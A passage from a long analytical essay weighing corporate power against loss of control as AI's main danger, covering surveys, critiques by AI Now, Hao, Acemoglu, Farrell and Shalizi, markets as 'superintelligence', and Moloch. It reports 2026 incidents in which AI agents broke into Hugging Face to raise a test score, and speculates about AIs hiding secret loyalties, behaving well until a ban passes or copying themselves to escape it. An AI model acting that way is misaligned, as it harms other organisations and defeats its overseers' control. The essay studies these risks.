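Surveys suggest that many people have both fears. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that AI's effect on inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most of the researchers invited didn't reply, so the figures may exaggerate how worried the field is, but they suggest that fear of AI isn't limited to a few billionaires.

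Chiang's claim fits the general public better. In a survey published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Chiang described such fears to Klein, and a generous welfare state would probably relieve some of them. However, fear of capitalism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a Pew survey of 25 countries later that year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans, although South Korea spends a smaller share of its national income on social programmes. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against Chiang's claim.

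All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026. Chiang was writing when the machines he discussed were still imaginary, so it was natural to ask what had shaped people's ideas of them. Since then, AI agents with no shareholders or experience of running a start-up have attacked Hugging Face, and people who worry about such agents can point to that attack.

Many of those agents had enough insight to recognize that the attack was unethical, so an AI system that can question a plan may still carry it out. Critics of capitalism can still argue that commercial competition led OpenAI to build such agents before it could control them reliably. But that would make capitalism a cause of the danger from AI, and people who fear that danger would not be mistaken about what they fear.

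## The claim that the main danger is corporate power, not rogue machines

Someone could reject Chiang's explanation of why people fear AI and still think AI is dangerous mainly because of the companies that own it. This claim combines two theses. The first is that AI strengthens companies against workers, citizens and governments. The second is that this matters more than the risk of losing control of AI. Supporters often give evidence for one thesis and draw conclusions about the other. But the first could be true even if the second is false, since AI could make companies more powerful and still pose a greater danger through loss of control.

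### How AI could strengthen companies

*Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West 2025), argues for the first thesis at length, starting with computing power and data. Around 2012 it became clear that researchers could greatly improve AI by applying more computing power and data to existing methods. A few technology firms already had more of both than anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic later became leading AI developers too, but with backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that AI start-ups can't reach enough customers without the big firms' infrastructure.

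Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, emphasizes surveillance more. She argues that advertising companies could build modern AI because they had spent years collecting personal data, and that AI gives them both a reason to collect more data and new ways to use it against people.

One such use is surveillance pricing, in which a company charges each customer a different price based on what it knows about them. Suppose a taxi ride costs a company 3 to provide, and three customers would pay up to 6, 7 and 9 for it. If everyone must pay the same price, the company does best by charging 6, which earns it a profit of 9 and saves the customers a total of 4 compared with what they would have paid. If the company knows each customer's limit, it can charge 6, 7 and 9 and make 13, taking the 4 that the customers would have saved. Surveillance pricing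 can also help some customers, since the same data might lead the company to offer a ride for 4 to someone who couldn't afford 6.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with wages. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they reject the common assumption that technology that makes workers more productive will eventually raise their pay. An employer decides whether to hire by considering what one more worker would add, and this can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse each pack 100 boxes a day. The owner buys machines that let 20 people do the same work, so output per worker rises to 500 boxes. But if the machines do nearly all the packing, a 21st worker might add only 50 boxes, and the owner has less reason than before to hire anyone or pay them well.

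Acemoglu and Johnson point to early industrial Britain, where real wages barely rose for decades while factories spread. Wages later rose substantially, partly because new technology created new kinds of work and partly because workers gained unions and the vote. They therefore don't think AI must hurt workers, but they expect companies to choose AI that replaces and monitors people unless someone can make them choose differently.

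The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, compares AI companies to colonial empires because they take other people's writing and art as data and rely on badly paid workers in poorer countries. Some workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter such material out of its products. Hao argues that the companies justify this with a civilizing mission, claiming they must build superhuman AI before someone worse does.

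That story is also useful in lobbying, because it makes any restriction seem to help a rival. Brennan and colleagues similarly say that the supposed race with China has helped the industry avoid scrutiny and persuade governments to give data centres billions of dollars in tax exemptions.

AI has weakened some powerful companies too. In September 2025 a judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with its search engine. By July 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap with the leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI companies also remain subject to government control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several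 weeks that summer, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

But governments may find it harder to restrain AI companies as more people's savings depend on them. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Brennan and colleagues thought in 2025 that these expectations were a bubble and that AI often failed at basic tasks. Their case for the first thesis doesn't depend on either view, and AI that works better gives its owners, if anything, more power. They say their case holds whether or not the technology works well.

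### What "more important" means

The second thesis could mean that corporate power is a more certain danger, a more urgent one or a worse one. There is good reason to call it more certain, because the Kenyan workers have already done their low-paid work, whereas nobody knows whether AI will ever escape human control. But a society can recover from low wages and unfair prices, but not from extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As its title suggests, we need less evidence to take a threat seriously when the possible harm is enormous.

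Many supporters of the second thesis doubt that AI will become capable enough to escape control. Brennan and colleagues call artificial general intelligence (AGI) a mythology that serves the companies claiming to build it. They note that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. That definition is a good reason to distrust how the companies use the term, but it isn't evidence of what their systems will be able to do.

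A better argument for the second thesis is that companies decide how quickly to build AI and how carefully to test it, so the public could reduce both dangers by gaining power over companies. This is probably true of some measures, such as independent inspection. Other measures would reduce one danger and increase the other. If a government broke up the leading AI company, customers and workers would have more choice, but more companies would be racing, each afraid to slow down. If it instead put all advanced AI into a single closely guarded project, slowing down would be easier, but whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Anyone choosing between these policies has to judge how likely each danger is.

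### The distraction argument

Many critics avoid this comparison by arguing that talk of extinction does harm in itself. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
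2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose sharply to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a more likely cause than talk of existential risk, and that it also led more people to worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they already had money and influence, and industries such as tobacco usually play down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond quickly to present harms that embarrass them. In 2024, for example, Google took its image generator offline because it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

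As evidence about politicians, the paper cites California, where in 2024 the governor signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. It also rejects the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and many laws could reduce both kinds of harm. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, but allows that some distraction is possible.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk from AI, but readers can check the argument for themselves. Part of it is out of date, because politicians now do more about future AI than they did in 2024. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the legislators behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. These laws are not evidence that anyone neglected present harms to pass them.

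Swoboda and colleagues also dismiss the claim about investment too quickly. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google built superhuman AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Worry about AI therefore helped create two of the leading developers, which supports the complaint in *Artificial Power* that people who warn of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. But speeding up the industry is a different charge from distracting people, and anyone who fears losing control of AI should be at least as troubled by it as AI Now is.

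### Testing whether warnings distract people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

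One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

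The warnings about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that the warnings distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
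| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the table, the −0.42, suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%. They therefore used a stricter standard, which the −0.42 narrowly missed, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third study. Only the +0.18 clearly met the standard, and it suggests that warnings about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

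This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. But it measures opinions just after people have read a few headlines. Readers can easily worry about both kinds of risk, but critics are often more concerned about editors and legislators, who have limited space and time to give them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public. They found more concern when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction would be a poor subject for a company trying to distract people, and campaigners who fear that humans will lose control of AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

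### Positions that join the two dangers

Some writers think corporate power and loss of control make each other worse. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued this in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He thought the angry dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hid a more important one, between those who want AI to be profitable and those who want it to be humane. He answered the common claim that we could simply unplug a dangerous AI system by arguing that it might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange, because it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

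One objection to Lovely is that non-capitalist governments also take terrible risks. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979. Lovely has replied that a government has to weigh growth against stability and popular support, and is more likely than a company to make sacrifices to reduce a risk that everyone faces. This reply is more convincing for democracies than for the Soviet Union.

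*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, an online post from the same year, applies the vocabulary of AI safety to the companies. Researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within days and forced out most of the board. The post calls this incorrigibility, regardless of who was right, because the board was supposed to be in control. It also compares the companies' lobbying and fundraising to an AI system seeking power, and OpenAI's quiet removal of its ban on military work to a system escaping its constraints.

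A Google DeepMind employee objected that much of this applies equally to individual safety researchers, who also want money and influence. The post's author replied that a slightly wrong goal does far more damage when something powerful pursues it, and that researchers lack a company's money or power. That seems fair, but the comparison has another weakness. Altman returned because many people wanted him back, which is nearly the opposite of a machine resisting everyone. The episode is better evidence about who could stop OpenAI from using a dangerous system, since its board could not even replace its chief executive.

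In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio distinguishes the *control problem*, how to make an AI system behave as intended, from the *coordination problem*, how to stop any person, company or government from abusing it. Solving only the control problem would leave a company able to use obedient AI to take over its own government. If people solved the coordination problem perfectly, they wouldn't need to solve the control problem, because everyone could agree not to build systems that might escape control. Bengio doesn't expect perfect coordination, so he wants work on both problems.

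Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention from human rights. He answers that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet because they take attention from child labour. He adds that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about human rights both want governments to regulate AI, and that their quarrel mostly helps the companies' lobbyists, who have weakened or blocked laws in many countries.

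Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the most extreme combination of corporate power and AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. AI could replace soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help seize a country. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems whose makers secretly build in loyalties, and a few people having sole access to AI that is very good at strategy or hacking. The plotters could be the heads of an AI company as well as politicians or generals.

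In this scenario the AI is perfectly aligned with its owner, but the public has lost control of it. Some precautions would help against both this danger and rogue AI. An auditor checking an AI for secret loyalty to a chief executive would use many of the methods needed to find an aim that nobody intended. But Davidson and colleagues also want several parties to share access to the most powerful systems, while someone worried mainly about theft or escape might want as few people as possible to have access.

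### Whether talk of risk served the companies in 2026

Critics have long suspected that companies warn about future AI because the warnings make their products seem powerful and might lead to strict rules that keep out smaller rivals. In May 2023, for example, Altman told US senators that the government should license the most capable models. An established company could afford licensing more easily than a start-up could. Three events in 2026 tested this suspicion.

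On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing this down, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the first signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

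The second event was the White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC also requested marketing materials, and that eight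 state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

Someone who thinks these events refute the charge can point out that the companies' warnings hurt their own interests. The companies disclosed embarrassing incidents and then faced subpoenas about them. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back new models, which is expensive if the aim is only to advertise. The letter shows signs of sincerity too. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous, and people helping with their employer's marketing would have little reason to hide their names from it. The state legislators who wrote in September also wanted developers to coordinate on a slower pace, and they had no AI products to sell.

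On the other reading, the companies were helping to write rules for themselves. Nolan notes that the letter doesn't call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted only the option of a pause. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter, which the AI Safety Newsletter says had over 50,000 signatures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The companies also had a commercial reason to prefer an orderly international system, because in the two months before their letter the government had restricted their models with few published rules.

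The accord fits this second reading better than the letter does. On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards, and a board committee "will aim to" have met to review compliance. The companies therefore choose and pay the auditors who check them. *Artificial Power* had warned against this kind of arrangement, comparing it to letting the industry grade its own homework.

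The FTC's investigation counts against the idea that AI companies control their regulators, because it is compulsory and the companies didn't ask for it. But Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, explains that it concerns risks to consumers, unlike the agency's 2024 inquiry into how the big cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic affected competition. The FTC could therefore punish a company for misleading customers without reducing its market power. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The FTC hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

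Both readings can be true, because people can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their illegal sales. The bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were insincere. We also can't learn from the companies' motives whether AI could escape control, just as we can't from Chiang's account of technologists' fears.

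The companies' interests do matter for the design of the rules. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule makes everyone progress at half speed, that lead becomes a year. If everyone has to stop at a fixed level of capability, as OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November, the rival can catch up and the lead disappears. A leader that supported only the first rule might just be protecting its position, since supporting the fixed ceiling would mean giving up its lead. The letter's signatories asked for tools to pace AI without choosing between these rules, so their signatures don't show which kind of rule the companies would accept. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has considered making the accord binding. If it does, the changes each company lobbies for will be better evidence of its motives than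 anything it signed in 2026.

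## Markets as an existing superintelligence

Competition limits what the managers of any one company can do, so some writers compare AI to the whole market instead of to individual firms. They argue that people already live with a system that solves problems no human mind could solve. Some of them conclude that today's AI is only the latest of many such systems, while others think people lost control of the market long ago.

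### What a market computes

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no one person has in full. A committee of experts might collect the scientific part, but much of the rest concerns particular times and places, such as which cargo ship is about to leave port half empty. A shipper can make a living from knowing this, while a planner who waited for the statistics would probably learn about the ship too late to fill it.

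Hayek's answer was that prices carry this knowledge in condensed form. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery owner who has no idea what happened now has a reason to use less tin, perhaps by switching to glass jars, which makes glass slightly more expensive for everyone else. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although nobody ordered them to and few of them know why.

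The price is easy to use because it leaves out almost everything, but sometimes the missing information matters. The cannery can't tell from the price whether a strike has closed the mine for a month or the ore has run out, and it would want to know before paying for new machinery. Prices also leave out externalities, such as the harm done by carbon emissions.

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how much computing it would take to do the work of prices in the Soviet economy. In 1983 the country had about 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. Shalizi considered *linear programming*, a method of finding the plan that scores highest on a fixed measure without using more labour or materials than are available. In 2012 a good program could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes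 on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second.

But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places, which Shalizi thought very conservative, there are 12 billion variables. For the best methods he knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of variables, so a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long. If computing one plan without locations took a second, computing one with them would take roughly a thousand years.

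By the same formula, settling for a plan within 1% of the best instead of within 0.01% only halves the time. Ignoring most of the connections between products and giving each piece of the problem to a separate computer helps much more. Shalizi pointed out that each computer would then be very much like a firm. He cited work by Robert Axtell, who found that traders who exchange goods in pairs can get close to a stable set of prices in a number of steps that grows as *n*².

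| Increase in the number of variables | Increase in steps, central plan | Increase in steps, trading in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 times | 30 billion times | 1 million times |
| 1 million times | 10²¹ times | 1 trillion times |

This comparison overstates what the market does, because the traders don't solve the planner's problem. The outcome they reach depends on who happened to trade with whom, and in what order. They also don't have to decide what the economy is for. A planner must choose how many towels are worth one bedsheet, whereas in a market that depends on what people can pay. A rich man who offers 3 for a loaf to feed his ducks will get it over a hungry family that can offer only 1.

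So a market does something no person can do, but it does only one kind of thing. It can't hold a conversation, so it isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Much of the coordination people credit to markets happens inside organizations, where most people work and bosses give orders. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon, who imagined a Martian looking at the Earth through a telescope that showed organizations in green and market transactions in red. The Martian would see large green areas joined by red lines.

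The thousand-year estimate doesn't limit what AI could do either. Computing sometimes improves much faster than people expect. According to the optimization expert Martin Grötschel, a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. More importantly, an AI system seeking money or power wouldn't have to plan a whole economy, because it could use market prices like everyone else. A commenter in the forum discussion *Central planning is intractable* thought it extremely unlikely that relying on our financial system would be the best an AI could do.

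### Living among shoggoths

Shalizi had already used markets to argue with people who expected a *Singularity*, a moment when superhuman machines transform the world beyond recognition. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that it was over by the end of 1918. The industrial revolution had made technology grow unpredictably, upended how people lived, and created vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and modern bureaucracies. He said these systems had a drive to expand, avoiding the word "purpose" because it would have made them sound too human.

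In June 2023 he and the political scientist Henry Farrell applied this idea to chatbots in *The Economist*. Their article, *Behold the AI shoggoth*, is about a popular internet drawing of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebelled against its makers. In the drawing, the monster hides behind a human mask and a smiley face. The joke is that a polite chatbot conceals something alien that may turn on us.

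Farrell and Shalizi agreed that language models are shoggoths, but thought people had lived among shoggoths for centuries. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) explains that before modern times, people mostly knew whoever they traded with or took orders from. Modern societies are too large for that, so they depend on systems that condense huge amounts of human knowledge. Markets condense it into prices, bureaucracies into categories and rules, and democracies into things like opinion polls. A language model does something similar with text. Farrell thinks none of these systems is intelligent or makes choices of its own, though each has tendencies that no particular person intended.

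Farrell concluded that AI would not rise up against people "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. This comparison plays down the risk of a takeover, but he didn't mean it as good news. He thinks such systems can seem monstrous to people who lose their jobs because of a distant economic change or are misclassified by an official.

In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi noted that the old shoggoths, markets and states, "actually run on human beings", whereas the new one, the language model, takes in what people have written. If everyone refused to trade tomorrow, there would be no market, but a language model would keep working as long as it had computers and electricity. Markets and states need people's cooperation, as companies do, so centuries of living with them are weaker evidence about a system that doesn't need it.

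### A new social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argued that we should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as a way of using information that other people have gathered. They compared the models to cultural technologies, such as writing and libraries, and to *social technologies*, institutions such as markets and bureaucracies that process information and coordinate people on a large scale. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model has summarized.

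Such summaries are *lossy*, meaning they leave out information that nobody can recover from them. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

Farrell and colleagues think the effects of large models might be comparable to those of print or markets. People eventually tempered the effects of those earlier inventions with other institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues add that people inside and outside the industries had to work for these institutions. The precedent is therefore reassuring only if people do the same for AI.

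Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument in their 2026 paper "AI as Social Technology". In a passage quoted by Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, they call it "a category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They would rather ask what each system leaves out and who benefits from the omission.

One of their examples is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago, which sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade requires a quality score of 80. One farmer brings grain that scores 90 and gets the top-grade price, with nothing extra for the additional 10 points. Another brings grain that scores 70 and gets the lower price. The grain elevator's owner, who buys from both, can mix equal parts to reach exactly 80 and sell all of it as top grade. Farmers knew that something like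 this was costing them money but found it hard to organize against what looked like a technical standard.

Bad summaries can also kill people. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that AI could make this kind of failure worse if officials rely on models that smooth over inconvenient facts. Such models are least reliable in rare situations, and their output may not show when this is happening.

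Farrell and Shalizi also think expecting machine agents can lead to bad decisions now. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person said it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026.

Compact offers a Marxist explanation of why so many people picture the Singularity as the arrival of a superhuman machine. The novelist Vernor Vinge's influential 1993 essay described that possibility and three others, which all involved people, for example by joining them closely to computers. Compact argues that the machine version became the popular one because capitalism accustoms people to seeing their own work as an alien force that controls them. Like Chiang's account of Silicon Valley, this can at most explain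 why the belief is popular.

### Capitalism as a machine intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land also thinks that capitalism and AI are closely connected, but he draws a far more extreme conclusion. In a 2014 talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, he said that a single question had guided his interests for twenty years: whether the two are heading toward the same end. He had noticed that defenders of free markets and builders of intelligent machines both kept returning to the idea that complex order can arise from simple parts without anyone directing it.

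Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop. Commerce pays for industry, industry creates more commerce, and each round makes the next one stronger. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback, correcting any drift to keep a room at the same temperature. Land thinks that capitalism's growth has no purpose beyond itself, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He doesn't want anyone to stop the process, but his account is alarming to readers who care what happens to mankind.

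In his 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by something artificially intelligent. D'Ancona quotes the line in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Epoch Magazine explains that, for Land, an AI that doesn't fully exist yet is already selecting the path to its arrival.

We can explain why capitalism seems to be heading somewhere without supposing that an effect can come before its cause, which nobody has ever observed. Companies that reinvest their profits tend to outgrow those that don't, so an economy can keep expanding without aiming at anything. The growth figures also show little sign of a runaway process. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Each year's growth builds on the last, which is a kind of feedback, but the rate has not kept rising. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*,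 a journal article on Land, credits him with following real tendencies in capitalism. It also finds contradictions in his work that are good reason to doubt that capital has broken free of human beings.

### Competition that nobody wants

Scott Alexander, who later replied to Chiang, described a similar process that requires no intelligence. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) discusses *multipolar traps*, in which competition for one thing makes everyone sacrifice something else they all value. Alexander took Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, whom he had been reading in the same month as Bostrom and Land.

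In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi counts fourteen traps in the essay, including one about fishermen who would all be better off if they used filters. Suppose ten fish farms share a lake, and each earns 100 before the cost of pollution. Each farm without a filter pollutes the lake, which costs all ten farms 10 each, and a filter costs 30 to run. If all ten use filters, each makes 70. But any farm that removes its filter saves 30 and loses only 10, so it gains 20 whatever the others do. If all ten remove their filters, each loses 100 to pollution and makes nothing.

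Unlike the factory owners in the earlier example, who profited at their neighbours' expense, these polluters ruin themselves, and they may all foresee this. According to a reader's summary, *Notes on Moloch (ancient god of child sacrifice)*, Alexander thought that incentives create many existing systems that nobody wanted. His example was Las Vegas, which he thought existed because of a weakness in how people's brains respond to rewards.

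Alexander doubted that an authoritarian state could escape these traps, because foreign rivals without its scruples would outcompete it. His best hope was what he called a Gardener, something powerful enough to end such competition and guided by human values. A superintelligence might fill this role. But building a safe one takes time and care, which are among the first things a developer is tempted to give up when rivals are close behind.

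The title of Zvi's reply is a fair objection. If competition always destroyed whatever people valued, very little would be left, yet people have weekends, parks and fish. Competition is usually imperfect, so a farm with a good location can afford its filter. The farmers can also change the rules. In the example, a fine of more than 20 for removing a filter would keep all ten filters in place. Governments did something similar with CFCs by restricting trade with countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol.

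Alexander's argument applies quite directly to AI, because AI companies compete with one another. Russell said that Amodei and Hassabis wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did, which puts them in much the same position as the fish farmers. This is a reason to worry about how companies will build AI, but it doesn't make the market a precedent for what an AI system would do.

### Why a market can't scheme

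A market can't scheme, because it has no plan and no idea of who might interfere with one. Oil companies may fight a carbon tax, but the price system passes it on. In February 1942, shortly after entering the Second World War, the United States stopped the production of civilian cars. The carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft, and car production didn't resume until 1945. Shareholders might have objected, but the market itself could not anticipate the ban or hide its assets.

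This is good evidence that people can override a market when they badly want to, but poor evidence about AI systems that can plan. Such a system might anticipate the ban and behave well until the threat had passed, or copy itself to computers where the ban didn't apply. The deflationary argument works only if AI systems, like markets, can't plan around attempts to control them, and some may be able to.

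The harm that markets do shows that a system can hurt people, and be hard to change, without having a goal of its own. It can't show that a machine with a bad goal would pursue it ruthlessly, because markets have no single goal, only the different goals of each buyer and seller. It therefore supports the worry about gradual disempowerment much better than the fear of a paperclip maximizer. Even so, markets have always needed people as workers and customers, and an economy that could run without people would be a different case.

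### Whether the account fits AI agents

In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", which was a reasonable description of a chatbot but leaves out a lot about the agents of 2026. Developers put a language model inside software that lets it run programs, see the results and try again, and train it to complete tasks. The systems that broke into Hugging Face were agents by the definition in *Aligned with Whom?*, because we can usefully describe them as pursuing a better test score.

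OpenAI had set the test they were trying to pass, so they weren't self-motivated. But an assigned goal is enough to cause the trouble people worry about, as in Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot.

Farrell and colleagues did allow for something like this. They saw no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day revise its beliefs and set new goals as people do, but they said that such systems were still very far from human abilities and that language models weren't among them. They could therefore call the agents of 2026 a new kind of system with a language model as one of its parts. Their description of language models would still hold, but it would no longer be a reason to worry less about what people build with them.

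Farrell and Shalizi offer a second defence in the 2026 paper, that language models are not optimizers. They cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become a "hot mess" the longer they reason. If this remains true, an agent's long plans may fail before they become dangerous. But the Hugging Face agents sometimes failed to coordinate and still broke in, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make agents more reliable over long tasks.

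Farrell and Shalizi's best answer is probably that the attack was also an organizational failure, since OpenAI set up the test badly and was slow to notice what had happened. Anyone who considers only the machines' goals will miss most of this failure, including the parts that are easiest to fix. Farrell and Shalizi would ask who decided what to monitor, what the monitoring left out and who was harmed, and these are good questions whether or not the machines are agents.

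But a system can be both a social technology and an agent. A company processes information and coordinates people, and Kuipers argued that it is also an agent. The charge of a category error is therefore too strong. The idea of a lossy summary even helps explain what went wrong, because a test score summarizes what OpenAI wanted much as a price summarizes the scarcity of tin. The agents acted on the score and broke into another company, which is more serious than the money a cannery may waste on glass jars when it acts on a misleading price.

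## What happens to the comparison when AI runs the firm

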